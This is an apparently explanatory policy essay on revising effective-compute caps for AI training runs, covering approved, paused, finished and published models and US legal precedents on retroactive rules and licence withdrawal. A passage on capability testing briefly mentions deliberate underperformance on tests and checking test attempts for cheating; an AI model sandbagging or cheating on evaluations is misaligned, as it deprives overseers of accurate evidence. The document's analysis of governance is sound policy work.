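A change of definition can have the same effect as a change of rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An authority could reasonably include data in A or leave it out. Suppose the reference year is 2019, M dates from 2025 and the authority starts counting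 data. On these figures, A at M's date rises twelvefold, so K must rise by the same factor to keep the same standard. The factor for a large model could be quite different, because these runs were tiny and the gains may depend on scale.

K should stay the same if the legislators chose it for another reason, such as a judgement about what reference-year methods could do with 10²⁶ FLOP. The law therefore needs to record why they chose K. It should also fix the formula for restating K, because an authority free to choose its own formula could relax the cap and call the change a technical correction.

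### Mixed rules

An authority can combine the two rules, but it still has to answer the objection that later restraint can't undo a capability that already exists.

The simplest way to combine the two is to judge each approved run by its original figure and set future caps using fully revised data. The authority must then correct past progress as well as the latest year's rate. Suppose it learns in the third year that progress has been sixfold every year. If it keeps A = 9 for the second year and multiplies by 6, it gets A = 54 and a raw cap of 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it also corrects the earlier years, A is 216 and the raw cap is 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

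*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar way to update a raw threshold. An expert panel would meet regularly, and regulators could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier ones. The limit would include a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise.

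Even future caps may be hard to revise between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in controls, concludes that countries would have to renegotiate its proposed thresholds continuously. The scheme could not stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving out the controls. A treaty could avoid some of these negotiations by fixing the formula for A in advance, but only for as long as governments accepted the results.

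This combination stops the authority from approving more oversized models, but it doesn't remove the two in the example. How many get through depends on how quickly the authority discovers the error. At two oversized runs a month, it would approve 24 if it took a year to find the error and four if it took two months. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs an update.

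The authority could also publish a provisional figure that becomes final on a fixed date. For example, it could give a central estimate of 9 and a cautious one of 36, then settle on a final value six months later. A developer with approval for 10²⁵ FLOP could use 2.8 × 10²⁴ immediately and the rest only if the final figure allowed it. This is the only one of the three designs that deals with the objection before the developer creates the excess capability. The drawback is that training could be delayed. At their rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would reach the provisional limit in about a week and a half, and the developer would then have to find other work for them.

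Six months could be enough to resolve some disagreements, such as why OpenAI's loss has fallen so much faster since the break that Cotra and Denain found in February 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is two years of research reaching OpenAI's models at once, after the company had struggled to scale up pre-training. In that case, A may have jumped once and then returned to its old rate of growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is a measurement artefact, although he doubts it. Results from a few more models could show which explanation is right. But a better method might not appear for years, and after the final date it could affect only future caps.

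The authority could also use a true-up, which deducts any excess from the developer's later allowance. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcing compute limits to taxation, in which a government withholds tax from wages and can later collect what it missed. In the running example, the excess is 2.6 × 10²⁶ reference-year FLOP. If the developer could normally train one model at K each year, it would have to give up more than two and a half years' allowance because of the authority's error. If it gave up half its allowance each year, the deductions would last more than five years.

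Back taxes work because a government mainly cares about the total it collects. A cap on effective compute limits the most capable model anyone may train, and a true-up that makes next year's model smaller doesn't make this year's less capable. Credits for wrongly refused runs have a similar problem, since a developer that used one to exceed K would create the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. A true-up is therefore a poor way to limit danger, but it is a reasonable way to address unfairness, because it reduces the advantage of applying just before a revision and, between states, could give a rival time to catch up.

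### What divides the two sides

People may disagree about the rules because they disagree about how dangerous one excess run would be. If a model at 3.6 times K is only slightly more dangerous than one at K, a few such models may be acceptable for the sake of predictable law. The authority could then leave approved runs alone and correct the cap for everyone else. If one such model could cause a catastrophe, a current-data rule gives little protection, because the developer may finish training before the estimate is revised. Heim and Koessler make the related point that for large and irreversible harms, regulators need a way to judge risk in advance as well as measure harm after it happens.

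In that case, the authority needs a margin before training begins. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a factor of ten or so for future improvements made after pre-training. With the same margin for errors in A, the raw cap in the running example would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After the revision from 9 to 36, the largest run the authority could have approved would still be only 0.4 times K. But it would have refused all five applications, including three that were under the cap on its best estimate at the time and a fourth that would have been under it after the downward revision.

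The expected size of revisions also matters. If A usually changed by a few per cent, the rules would give different answers only for runs very close to the cap. Present estimates are much less certain than that. METR's range for Anthropic illustrates this uncertainty, although it measures general improvement and not training efficiency. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year and that pace became 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, the new yearly gain would be between 3.3-fold and 24-fold.

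Small developers would probably also find it harder to plan around such a range. If the authority told a large company that the final cap would be between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company might manage by spreading its chips over many projects. A startup that can afford only one run would probably have to plan for the bottom of the range or not train at all. A current-data rule would therefore favour the companies that can best bear the loss of a cancelled run, and these often have enough chips to finish before a revision.

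## What should happen to a training run that has already been approved?

Under a current-data rule, the authority may find that an approved run is over the cap, but it still has to decide what to do about it. Its options narrow as the run advances. Before training starts, the authority can shrink the run, which has not yet given anyone a dangerous capability. Once the developer has published the finished model, the authority may have no way to get it back.

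In the running example, revising A from 9 to 36 puts the approved run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 3.6 times the cap, K. The largest run that fits under the cap is now 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 28% of the approved size.

### Approved but not started

At this stage the developer has leased chips and prepared data, but there is no model. The authority can remove all the excess risk by cutting the permitted run to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a later revision brings A back to 9, the authority can restore the run's original size. The developer loses time and some money, and the authority could repay the money. Grandfathering is hardest to defend here, because it would create an avoidable danger to spare one company a mostly financial loss.

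An approval can also go out of date when the estimate hasn't been revised. A developer that waits a year before starting will train with that year's methods. If progress is threefold a year, A will grow from 9 to 27, and the run's effective compute will be 2.7 times K even if the original estimate was exactly right. A permit therefore needs either an expiry date or a description of the methods the developer may use.

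The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues ties a run's approval to its training methods. Before any run above 10²² FLOP starts, a country must report it to the coalition's technical body and provide the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or require changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body agrees in advance on small changes the developer may make during the run. A developer that waited a year after approval to start training would still have to use the old methods.

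This requires developers to reveal a great deal. To limit the damage, the draft requires access to the data to be supervised and logged, and forbids inspectors to take any of it away. A national authority that wanted less intrusion could instead let permits expire after a few months.

### In progress

The approved run doesn't exceed the revised cap until it has used 28% of its operations. In general, if a run stood at a share s of K under the original figure and the authority multiplies A by r, the run reaches K after this fraction of its planned operations:

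fraction = 1 / (s × r)

Here s is 0.9, so the smallest revisions matter only at the very end of the run.

| Revised A | Effective compute of the whole run | Share of the run complete when it reaches K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × K | 100% |
| 12 | 1.2 × K | 83% |
| 18 | 1.8 × K | 56% |
| 36 | 3.6 × K | 28% |

A run that is still short of this point can continue while the authority decides. The authority has less time if the run uses more chips. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their rated speed, would finish the run in a little over three weeks. If the revision to 36 came when the run was 10% complete, the authority would have about four days to decide. With a thousand chips, it would have about six weeks.

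If the regulator needs more time, it can order a pause. During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, and can resume from the latest one with little lost work. The main cost is idle hardware. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 of them would have cost roughly $310 million. The developer could use these chips to run its existing models during the pause.

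Ending the run at 28% wastes more than pausing it would. Developers choose the number of parameters, and how quickly to shrink the adjustments made to them, to suit the planned length of a run, so a run that stops early usually produces a worse model than one designed for the shorter length. Some developers would rather start again with a smaller model, which would take another 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A checkpoint also provides evidence about this developer's own methods. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The authority could compare the loss at a checkpoint with the loss that reference-year methods would have reached after the same number of operations. If the developer's methods are no better than A = 9 implied, pre-training will not produce a more capable model than the law intended, whatever other companies have achieved. But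 this check comes before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much capability that stage will add.

The draft agreement lets the technical body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. A revised estimate of algorithmic progress would not by itself be grounds for such a pause, because the evidence has to come from monitoring.

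However, another clause in the same article might apply. It requires a country that discovers a run above the thresholds to report it, halt it if it is still under way, and obtain the technical body's approval before it resumes. The article also allows the technical body to change the thresholds, and it does not distinguish between runs that exceeded them from the start and runs that exceed them only because of a later change. Read literally, the clause would halt approved runs whenever the thresholds fell below them, though the inspectors' written approval arguably protects those runs. A law on effective compute would have to specify whether approved runs must halt in this situation, because its raw cap would change much more often than a treaty threshold.

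### Finished but not released

Once training has finished but before the model is released, the developer has paid for the whole run, and a ban on release would also cost it the revenue it expected. But the developer still holds the only copies, so the authority can have the model tested before outsiders get access. A temporary hold is far milder than a ban because the developer keeps its model and can release it if the tests, or a further revision of the estimate, turn out well.

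The model can still do harm while it is on hold. Thieves may copy its weights (the trained parameters), and the developer's staff can use it. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) warns that even a model fit for release becomes dangerous if someone can steal it. Anthropic proposes that developers protect the whole development environment against both insiders and outsiders, and that they publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would have to cover any model they use internally that is substantially riskier than those they sell.

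One of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework is automated AI research, which a company can pursue without releasing anything. If the authority is worried about this danger, a hold on release achieves little unless it also limits the developer's internal use of the model.

The authority could instead order the developer to delete the weights. There is some precedent for destroying valuable things that their owners had acquired lawfully. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Deleting weights is much harder to verify than scrapping warships, because inspectors who watch someone erase one copy of a file can't easily establish that there are no others. Deletion is also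 a poor response to an estimate that may change again, because if A later fell back to 9, the developer would have to repeat the entire run.

### In use

Most commercial models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers use them over the internet, so the developer can block particular uses, limit access to vetted customers or switch the model off. It can reverse any of these steps later. The burden falls partly on people who had no role in the approval. For example, a hospital or software company that has built a product on the model may need months to move to another.

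Withdrawing a model does not undo what users did while they had access to it. Other developers may have trained their own models on its answers, which passes on some of its capability. Anthropic wants developers to watch for this and report it to the government.

Anthropic also lists possible remedies against developers whose models pose serious risks. A government agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the violation. The agency could restrict the use of a model already on the market only in extreme cases. The framework suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power, such as making the agency go to court or allowing it to act only on specific violations. One such violation occurs when the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards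 active. A revised compute estimate is not among these violations, so it could at most prompt a new evaluation.

These remedies depend on the developer's control of the model. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards by further training. Taking down the official copy doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept this, although their draft is otherwise very strict. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, and the draft includes no measures to stop people from using them.

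Governments can still prepare for what people may do with such a model. Anthropic's framework includes measures to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". The most important of these take years to build, so governments can't build them in response to any one revision.

Publishing a model's weights should therefore need its own permission. The authority could approve a run and let the developer sell access to the model, but forbid publication of the weights until the estimate of A for that date had become final. Outside researchers who want to study the weights would have to wait, as would customers who don't want to depend on one supplier. This is a real drawback, but customers could buy access in the meantime, and no later order could reverse publication.

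### Used as the base for further training

Developers keep training a finished model to improve it or adapt it to new tasks. If the base model's effective compute is 3.6 times K, every model they train from it starts above the cap. A rule that lets people keep using the base model needs to state how much further they may train it.

The draft agreement has a rule of this kind for models that predate it. It generally limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, but limits post-training (training after the initial stage) to 10²³. It counts "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. This prevents a developer from resuming pre-training on an old model under the 10²⁴ limit. People may continue to use old models but can't change them much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so one further run could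 add no more than 2% to that.

A cap on effective compute could use the same ratio, allowing further training of up to a tenth of K, or 10²⁵ reference-year FLOP. That is 1.1 × 10²⁴ raw FLOP at A = 9, and 2.8 × 10²³ after A is revised to 36. The treaty draft uses a single date to separate old models from new ones, but under an effective-compute cap, every upward revision of A would create another group of old models. The law could define old models as those that were lawful when the authority approved them but exceed K on the latest estimate.

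A limit on operations is a crude way to control what further training adds. Enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its original training compute several times, and some take very little compute. Better prompting doesn't change the parameters, so it doesn't count as training.

The draft also sets its limit per run, and its definition of a training run doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model add up. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be within the limit but would total nine times the limit. An authority should count all further training since the approval toward the limit.

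Monitoring would still miss some further training of old models, because the draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under optimistic assumptions, such a cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it could reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. Anyone with half a million dollars of hardware and a copy of the weights could therefore exceed the limit for old models without using a monitored facility. The draft sets the threshold at 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find.

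### Refused under a figure that proved too strict

When an estimate is revised downward, there is no dangerous model to contain, but a developer that was wrongly refused has lost time, and its rivals may have gained a lead.

The authority can at least avoid adding to the delay. It could keep refused applications on file, recalculate them after every revision, and tell developers whose plans now fit that they may start. If permits specify the methods, it can also approve the original plan unchanged. In the running example, the refused run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes to 0.8 times K after A falls to 4, as long as the developer keeps to its year-old methods. The developer could choose between that run and one half the size using current methods. Most developers would probably prefer the cheaper run, unless they had already tested their code and prepared their data for the original one.

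An authority that must compensate developers from its own budget for wrong refusals, but pays nothing for wrong approvals, has a reason to approve doubtful runs. If the legislature wants to compensate developers, the money should come from elsewhere.

### What AI laws do about finished models

The existing laws avoid much of this difficulty because crossing a threshold only brings duties such as testing and reporting. A developer can start these after training has ended, but it can't undo operations it has already performed.

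EU authorities can also regulate a model without changing the threshold. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, the EU's rules allow them to designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. If a model turns out to be more capable than its training compute suggested, they can designate that model without changing the rules for others.

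CSIS notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the largest models, put obligations only on developers. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. This difference would matter if an authority wanted to withdraw a model, because an order to the developer does not bind a cloud company that hosts copies of published weights for its own customers.

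Anthropic would set a federal threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers that met it would be covered only if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, but it doesn't propose an efficiency factor to correct for this. It suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on capabilities.

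### Testing the model instead of revising the estimate

There is a good argument for judging every finished model this way. An authority relies on A before training because it has no model to test. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these. Once the model exists, the authority can test it and no longer has that reason to rely on A.

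Tests would also correct for A being a field-wide average. They could clear a developer whose methods were worse than average, and catch one whose methods were so good that its model was too capable even though the run was under the cap.

But testing is getting harder as models improve. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One of METR's main measures is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that results above 16 hours are unreliable, because too few of METR's tasks are hard enough. METR's November update added tasks that take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time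 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Many important tasks have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America describes two such tasks that METR also included in its tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans. These results may be reassuring for now, but they depend on expert opinion, which takes longer to collect than automatic scores and leaves more room for dispute. An authority that feared automated AI research would need tests of this kind.

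Evaluators also revise their measurements of capabilities. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of how long time horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). Over two years, growth would be 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

The results for single models are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examines the human completion times on which the measure depends. If these times were all off by the typical difference between two people, models' time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 15 hours could then have a true horizon of 6.5 or 35 hours. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%.

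The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal limit set in hours would be stricter in some parts of the scale than in others.

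Some of these errors would matter less if the authority compared models directly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, which suggests that mistakes in the human times mostly shift all models together. If the legislators chose K to prevent anything more capable than a known model M, the authority could test M and the new model on the same tasks. Much of the shared error would cancel, as it does when the authority restates K. The comparison works only if M is still available and the tasks are hard enough to separate the two models.

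Testing also takes time and staff. METR has the model attempt each task six times, about a thousand attempts in all, and then people check the suspicious ones for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks. This summer, METR's page still had no time horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and METR says its limited capacity prevents comprehensive coverage. A two-week delay is a modest burden for a finished but unreleased model, but two weeks is most of a three-week training run.

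Test results can justify stricter treatment than the estimate suggests more easily than they can justify more lenient treatment. A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but one that fails may succeed later with better prompting or a little more training, or may have underperformed because its developer wanted it to. A reassuring result may be enough to let the developer go ahead after a small revision, but after a fourfold revision the authority should want more, such as clear evidence from tests that the new model is weaker than M on the most difficult tasks, plus safeguards in case the tests missed something.

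### Matching the remedy to the size of the revision

Small revisions are more likely than large ones to be fully reversed, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues changed about twofold between its two versions. An authority should therefore be reluctant to impose lasting losses on developers over revisions of less than about twofold. If a larger revision proves partly wrong, the model may still be well above the cap.

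| Stage | Revision of less than about twofold | Larger revision |
|---|---|---|
| Approved but not started | Smaller permitted run | Smaller permitted run |
| In progress | Continue, with tests at checkpoints | Pause when the run reaches K, then shorten it unless tests support continuing |
| Finished but not released | Tests and added safeguards, then release | Hold release and limit internal use until the model has been compared with M |
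| In use on the developer's computers | Grandfathering, but no publication of weights | New tests and restricted access, then withdrawal if they find a dangerous capability |
| Weights already published | Limit on further training | Lower limit on further training, and preparation for misuse |
| Base for further training | Limit on total further training | No further training without a new approval |

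The twofold boundary is based on a judgement about how accurate present estimates are, and it should change as they improve. It also makes sense only if a model slightly over K is not much more dangerous than one at K. If the legislators set K just below a level they considered catastrophic, the stricter column should apply to small revisions too.

Any scheme like this is more lenient the further a developer has progressed, so a developer that expects A to rise has a reason to finish its run and release the model before the authority acts, or even to publish the weights so that no remedy remains. To prevent this, the authority could fix each run's stage on the day it announces that it is reviewing the estimate. A developer halfway through training that day would face the rules for a run in progress, even if it had finished by the time the new figure came out. The authority would also have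 to suspend publication of weights from the same day. Without these measures, a developer with ten thousand H100s and a month's notice of a revision could start and finish the entire run before the new figure took effect.

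## When does the law let an approval be changed or withdrawn?

In the running example, an authority approves a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when A is 9 and later raises A to 36. Its power to stop the run then depends largely on whether the law treats the revised estimate as a new rule, a new fact or the correction of an error.

If a regulation sets A at 9, the authority has to amend the regulation to change it to 36, so the revision is a new rule. US agencies generally can't apply a new rule to past conduct, so the operations the developer has already performed stay lawful. If the law instead forbids any run above K and leaves the value of A to the best available evidence, the revision is a new fact about the run and may give the authority grounds to withdraw the permit. If the authority published 9 only because an analyst mistyped a figure, it may have the power to correct its decision, even though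 the developer has spent money in reliance on it.

Whether an approval can be changed also depends on why the estimate was revised. Switching from loss to benchmarks changes what is measured, so it looks like a new rule even if the authority presents it as better statistics. A discovery that a known technique works unusually well in large runs looks like a new fact, because nobody had made a mistake when the authority published the figure of 9. A disclosure by another company that its models took a third of the compute analysts had assumed is harder to classify, because it corrects an error in the data but the developer's application contained no error. Legislators can decide whether A is a number set in a regulation or a matter of evidence, though they can't control why an estimate will change.

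### New rules and past conduct

The leading American case on retroactive rules, the Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), is about a revised statistic. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, reimbursed hospitals' costs up to limits that depended on an index of hospital wages in each area. In 1981 the Secretary of Health and Human Services removed wages paid by federal government hospitals from the index.

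Hospitals in Washington, D.C., sued, and in April 1983 a district court struck down the change because the department had not let the public comment on it. The department used the old index to settle the hospitals' accounts. In November 1984, after taking comments, it reissued the new index, backdated it to July 1981 and demanded that seven hospitals return more than $2 million.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the hospitals. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and a general power to make rules does not include making retroactive ones unless Congress grants that power "in express terms". The department pointed to a clause in the Medicare Act that provided for "suitable retroactive corrective adjustments" when the methods of calculating costs had resulted in a hospital being paid too little or too much. The Court read the clause as covering only individual cases,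 so the department could rework one hospital's total but couldn't retroactively change the formula for everyone.

A similar clause would let a compute authority audit a developer after a run and find that the run had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, but it would not let the authority replace A = 9 with A = 36 for every run it had approved that year.

The department also argued that it was only correcting an earlier mistake, and that the hospitals had known about the new index since 1981. The Court did not decide this point, because its reading of the Medicare Act had already settled the case. Justice Scalia rejected the argument in a separate opinion agreeing with the result. If an agency could reissue a rejected rule with retroactive effect, he reasoned, it could ignore the required procedures without consequence. An authority that had skipped a step when it first published A would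 face the same objection if it tried to backdate the corrected figure.

Scalia also distinguished rules that change the legal consequences of things people have already done, which are retroactive in the strict sense, from rules that govern only future conduct but make past investments less valuable. He called the second effect "secondary" retroactivity. His example was a tax on the future income of trusts set up when such income was untaxed. He thought agencies could make rules of the second kind, but that a court might strike one down as arbitrary if it made a substantial investment worthless after people had relied on the old rule.

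Suppose the run is 40% complete when the authority raises A to 36. The developer has used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already 1.4 times K on the new figure. A fine for those operations would be retroactive in the strict sense. An order to stop training or a ban on releasing the model would not be, because both govern what the developer does next. The developer could still argue that a ban on release makes its whole investment worthless. Scalia wrote only for himself, but his distinction explains why an authority could find it easier to restrict a finished model than to punish the company that trained it.

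Courts apply a similar presumption to Congress, although Congress, unlike an agency, can usually make laws that apply to the past. Unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, courts presume that a statute does not attach new legal consequences to events that were complete before it took effect. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court considered the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which gave victims of some kinds of job discrimination a new right to damages. The plaintiff's case was already on appeal when the Act passed, and the Court held that the new right did not apply to it. If Congress lowered K after a run had finished and did not mention earlier runs, the developer would probably not be liable for having trained the model.

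Congress has since given the health department a narrow power to make retroactive changes to Medicare. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the department may apply a substantive change retroactively only if the change is necessary to comply with the statute or if failing to apply it retroactively would be "contrary to the public interest". A compute law could copy this wording, but the authority could then invoke the public interest for almost any large upward revision. Legislators who wanted a firm limit could replace the public-interest condition with a test that anyone can check, such as whether the run exceeds K by more than a stated factor.

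### Withdrawing a licence

If the revision counts as a new fact, the authority can bring proceedings against the individual permit without needing a retroactive rule. In the United States, it would have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and treats permits and approvals as licences.

Under the Act's provision on licences in the U.S. Code, before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence, it must normally tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action and give the holder an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

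If the law lets a developer use its own figure, it might demonstrate compliance with evidence about its methods. For example, if the loss at a checkpoint shows that they are no better than A = 9 implied, the developer can argue that the revised average doesn't apply to its run. It can also comply by cutting the run to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only while the run is less than 28% complete. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips working at half their rated speed would reach that point in about six and a half days.

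A month's notice often gives a factory that exceeds its pollution limit enough time to install a filter and comply. This developer's entire training run takes a little over three weeks, so it would finish before the notice period ended. The authority can't avoid this by calling its order a pause, because the notice requirement also covers suspensions.

The authority would therefore probably rely on the public safety exception, and the developer would ask for evidence of danger. A test showing that a checkpoint can help design a weapon would be strong evidence. A higher estimate of average progress across the industry would be weaker evidence, especially if the previous estimate had also been wrong. The authority would have a better case if the legislature had stated in the law that any run above K endangers the public.

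The exception for wilful conduct would cover a developer that lied in its application, but it might not cover one that hurried to apply because it knew the official estimate of A was too low. If the application form requires only the planned number of operations, that developer has answered truthfully. An authority that wants to act against such developers should ask applicants for their own estimates of A and make approval conditional on an honest answer.

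These rules govern only procedure, so the authority has to find its reason for withdrawing a permit in the compute law or in the permit itself.

### Applications caught by a new standard

US air-pollution law has dealt with standards that change while an application is pending. Under the Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a major source of pollution must first show that the source will not cause or contribute to a breach of any national air-quality standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revises these standards as scientists learn more about the harm pollutants do. The Act also requires the agency to grant or deny a completed application within one year.

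Avenal Power applied in February 2008 to build a 600-megawatt gas plant in California, and the EPA accepted its application as complete that March. The agency missed its deadline for a decision, and by the time it decided, it had introduced new hourly standards for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide and a requirement for greenhouse gases. Avenal sued in March 2010 to get its permit under the old standards.

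The EPA first said that the law did not allow it to exempt Avenal from the new requirements. After what it called a policy review, it changed its position, granted the exemption and issued the permit in May 2011. Environmental groups challenged the decision, and the Ninth Circuit cancelled the permit in *Sierra Club v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). The court held that the Act requires the agency to apply the standards in force when it decides, even if it decides late. It agreed that fairness favoured Avenal, which had waited more than six years, but it would not disregard the statute's text. Under the Act, an applicant facing delay can sue to force the agency to decide, but is not entitled to the old standard.

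The Ninth Circuit noted that the EPA had usually created such exemptions through formal rulemaking, and it expressed no opinion on that practice. The following year, the EPA lowered the ozone limit from 0.075 to 0.070 parts per million and issued a regulation letting companies with sufficiently advanced applications meet the old limit. In *Murray Energy v. EPA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down this exemption too. Congress had required compliance with "any" standard, which the court held included the new one. Congress had also written its own exemption in 1977 for projects already under construction, which implied that it had not left the EPA free to add others. The agency had made similar exemptions since at least 1987, but the court held that past violations did not excuse a new one.

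The EPA argued that it needed the exemption to decide applications within a year, but the D.C. Circuit said the agency could meet that deadline by denying the applications.

An American court would probably treat a compute law that simply forbade runs above K the same way. If A rose from 9 to 36 while an application for 10²⁵ FLOP was pending, the authority would have to use 36 and refuse the application, even if the authority had caused the delay. A developer approved the day before the change would be in a much better position, because it had met the standard in force when the authority decided.

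Phasing in a revision or allowing a tolerance band would let the authority approve runs that it knew were above K. Both resemble the exemption that the D.C. Circuit struck down, and the authority could not rely on its general rulemaking power to adopt either. Legislators who want one should therefore put it in the statute.

The Avenal case suggests that courts may be too slow to stop a wrongly approved training run. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the permit more than three years after the EPA issued it. Such a ruling can still matter for a power plant, which takes a long time to build, but a developer with ten thousand H100s could have completed the approved run about fifty times in that time.

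### How nuclear regulators reopen a licence

Nuclear regulation offers a model for approvals that have already taken effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps learning about a reactor's risks over the decades it can run. When the NRC changes its requirements or its interpretation of them and orders the owner of an approved plant to modify it, the modification is called a backfit.

The eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* requires the NRC to justify most backfits in a documented analysis. The backfit must substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or national security, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. The rule lists nine factors for the analysis, including the change in the risk of an accidental release, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of downtime or construction delays, and whether the backfit is interim or final.

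The NRC does not have to meet this test when a plant needs the change to comply with its licence or existing rules, when the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or when the Commission is redefining what counts as adequate. It must still document its reasons, but it can do so afterwards if the danger requires immediate action. If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must order it whatever the cost. The owner can ordinarily choose how to reach the required level of safety.

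Suppose a compute authority used the same test, and A rose from 9 to 12, putting the approved run at 1.2 times the cap, K. To stop the run at K, when it was 83% complete, the authority would have to show that stopping would make the public substantially safer and was worth the cost to the developer, which could be difficult. The authority would have a much stronger case if A rose to 36 and the run was just starting, because stopping at K would prevent a model at 3.6 times the cap.

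But the cost test would never apply if K marked the limit of adequate protection. Any run above K would be unacceptable by definition, and the authority would have to act whenever an upward revision put a run over the cap. If the legislators had set K well below the dangerous level to leave a margin, a small excess would use up only part of that margin, and the authority could weigh the costs of acting. A law that borrows from the backfit rule therefore has to state what K represents. It could also set a second, higher limit above which costs no longer count.

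In 2015 the NRC's staff concluded that two nuclear plants in Illinois, Byron and Braidwood, did not comply and ordered a backfit. Exelon, which operated the plants, pointed out in its appeal that the NRC had twice approved its analysis of what would happen if an emergency cooling system started by accident. The staff called those approvals a "mistake of fact", which let them use the exception for compliance, so they did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost.

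Exelon appealed twice, and in September 2016 the NRC's Executive Director for Operations ruled in its favour. According to Morgan Lewis (2016), a law firm, he acknowledged the technical issues but focused on whether the exception applied. The exception was for plants that had failed to meet known and established standards because of an omission or a mistake of fact. It did not cover a new or modified interpretation of what compliance meant, so the staff could not rely on it even if their safety concern had merit.

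A revision of A could lead to the same argument. If the authority had counted a model's training compute twice, a correction from 9 to 12 would fix a mistake of fact. If it had instead fitted a different equation to the same data, as Ho and colleagues did between the two versions of their study, the developer could call the new figure a modified interpretation, and the authority would reply that the old equation had been wrong. Both descriptions would be reasonable, and a great deal of money would depend on which a court preferred.

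Nuclear regulators can handle such long disputes better than a compute authority could. The staff took about two years to write the order, and the appeals took another 11 months. The NRC's *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016) lists the review panel's report among its documents, and that report alone is 61 pages long.

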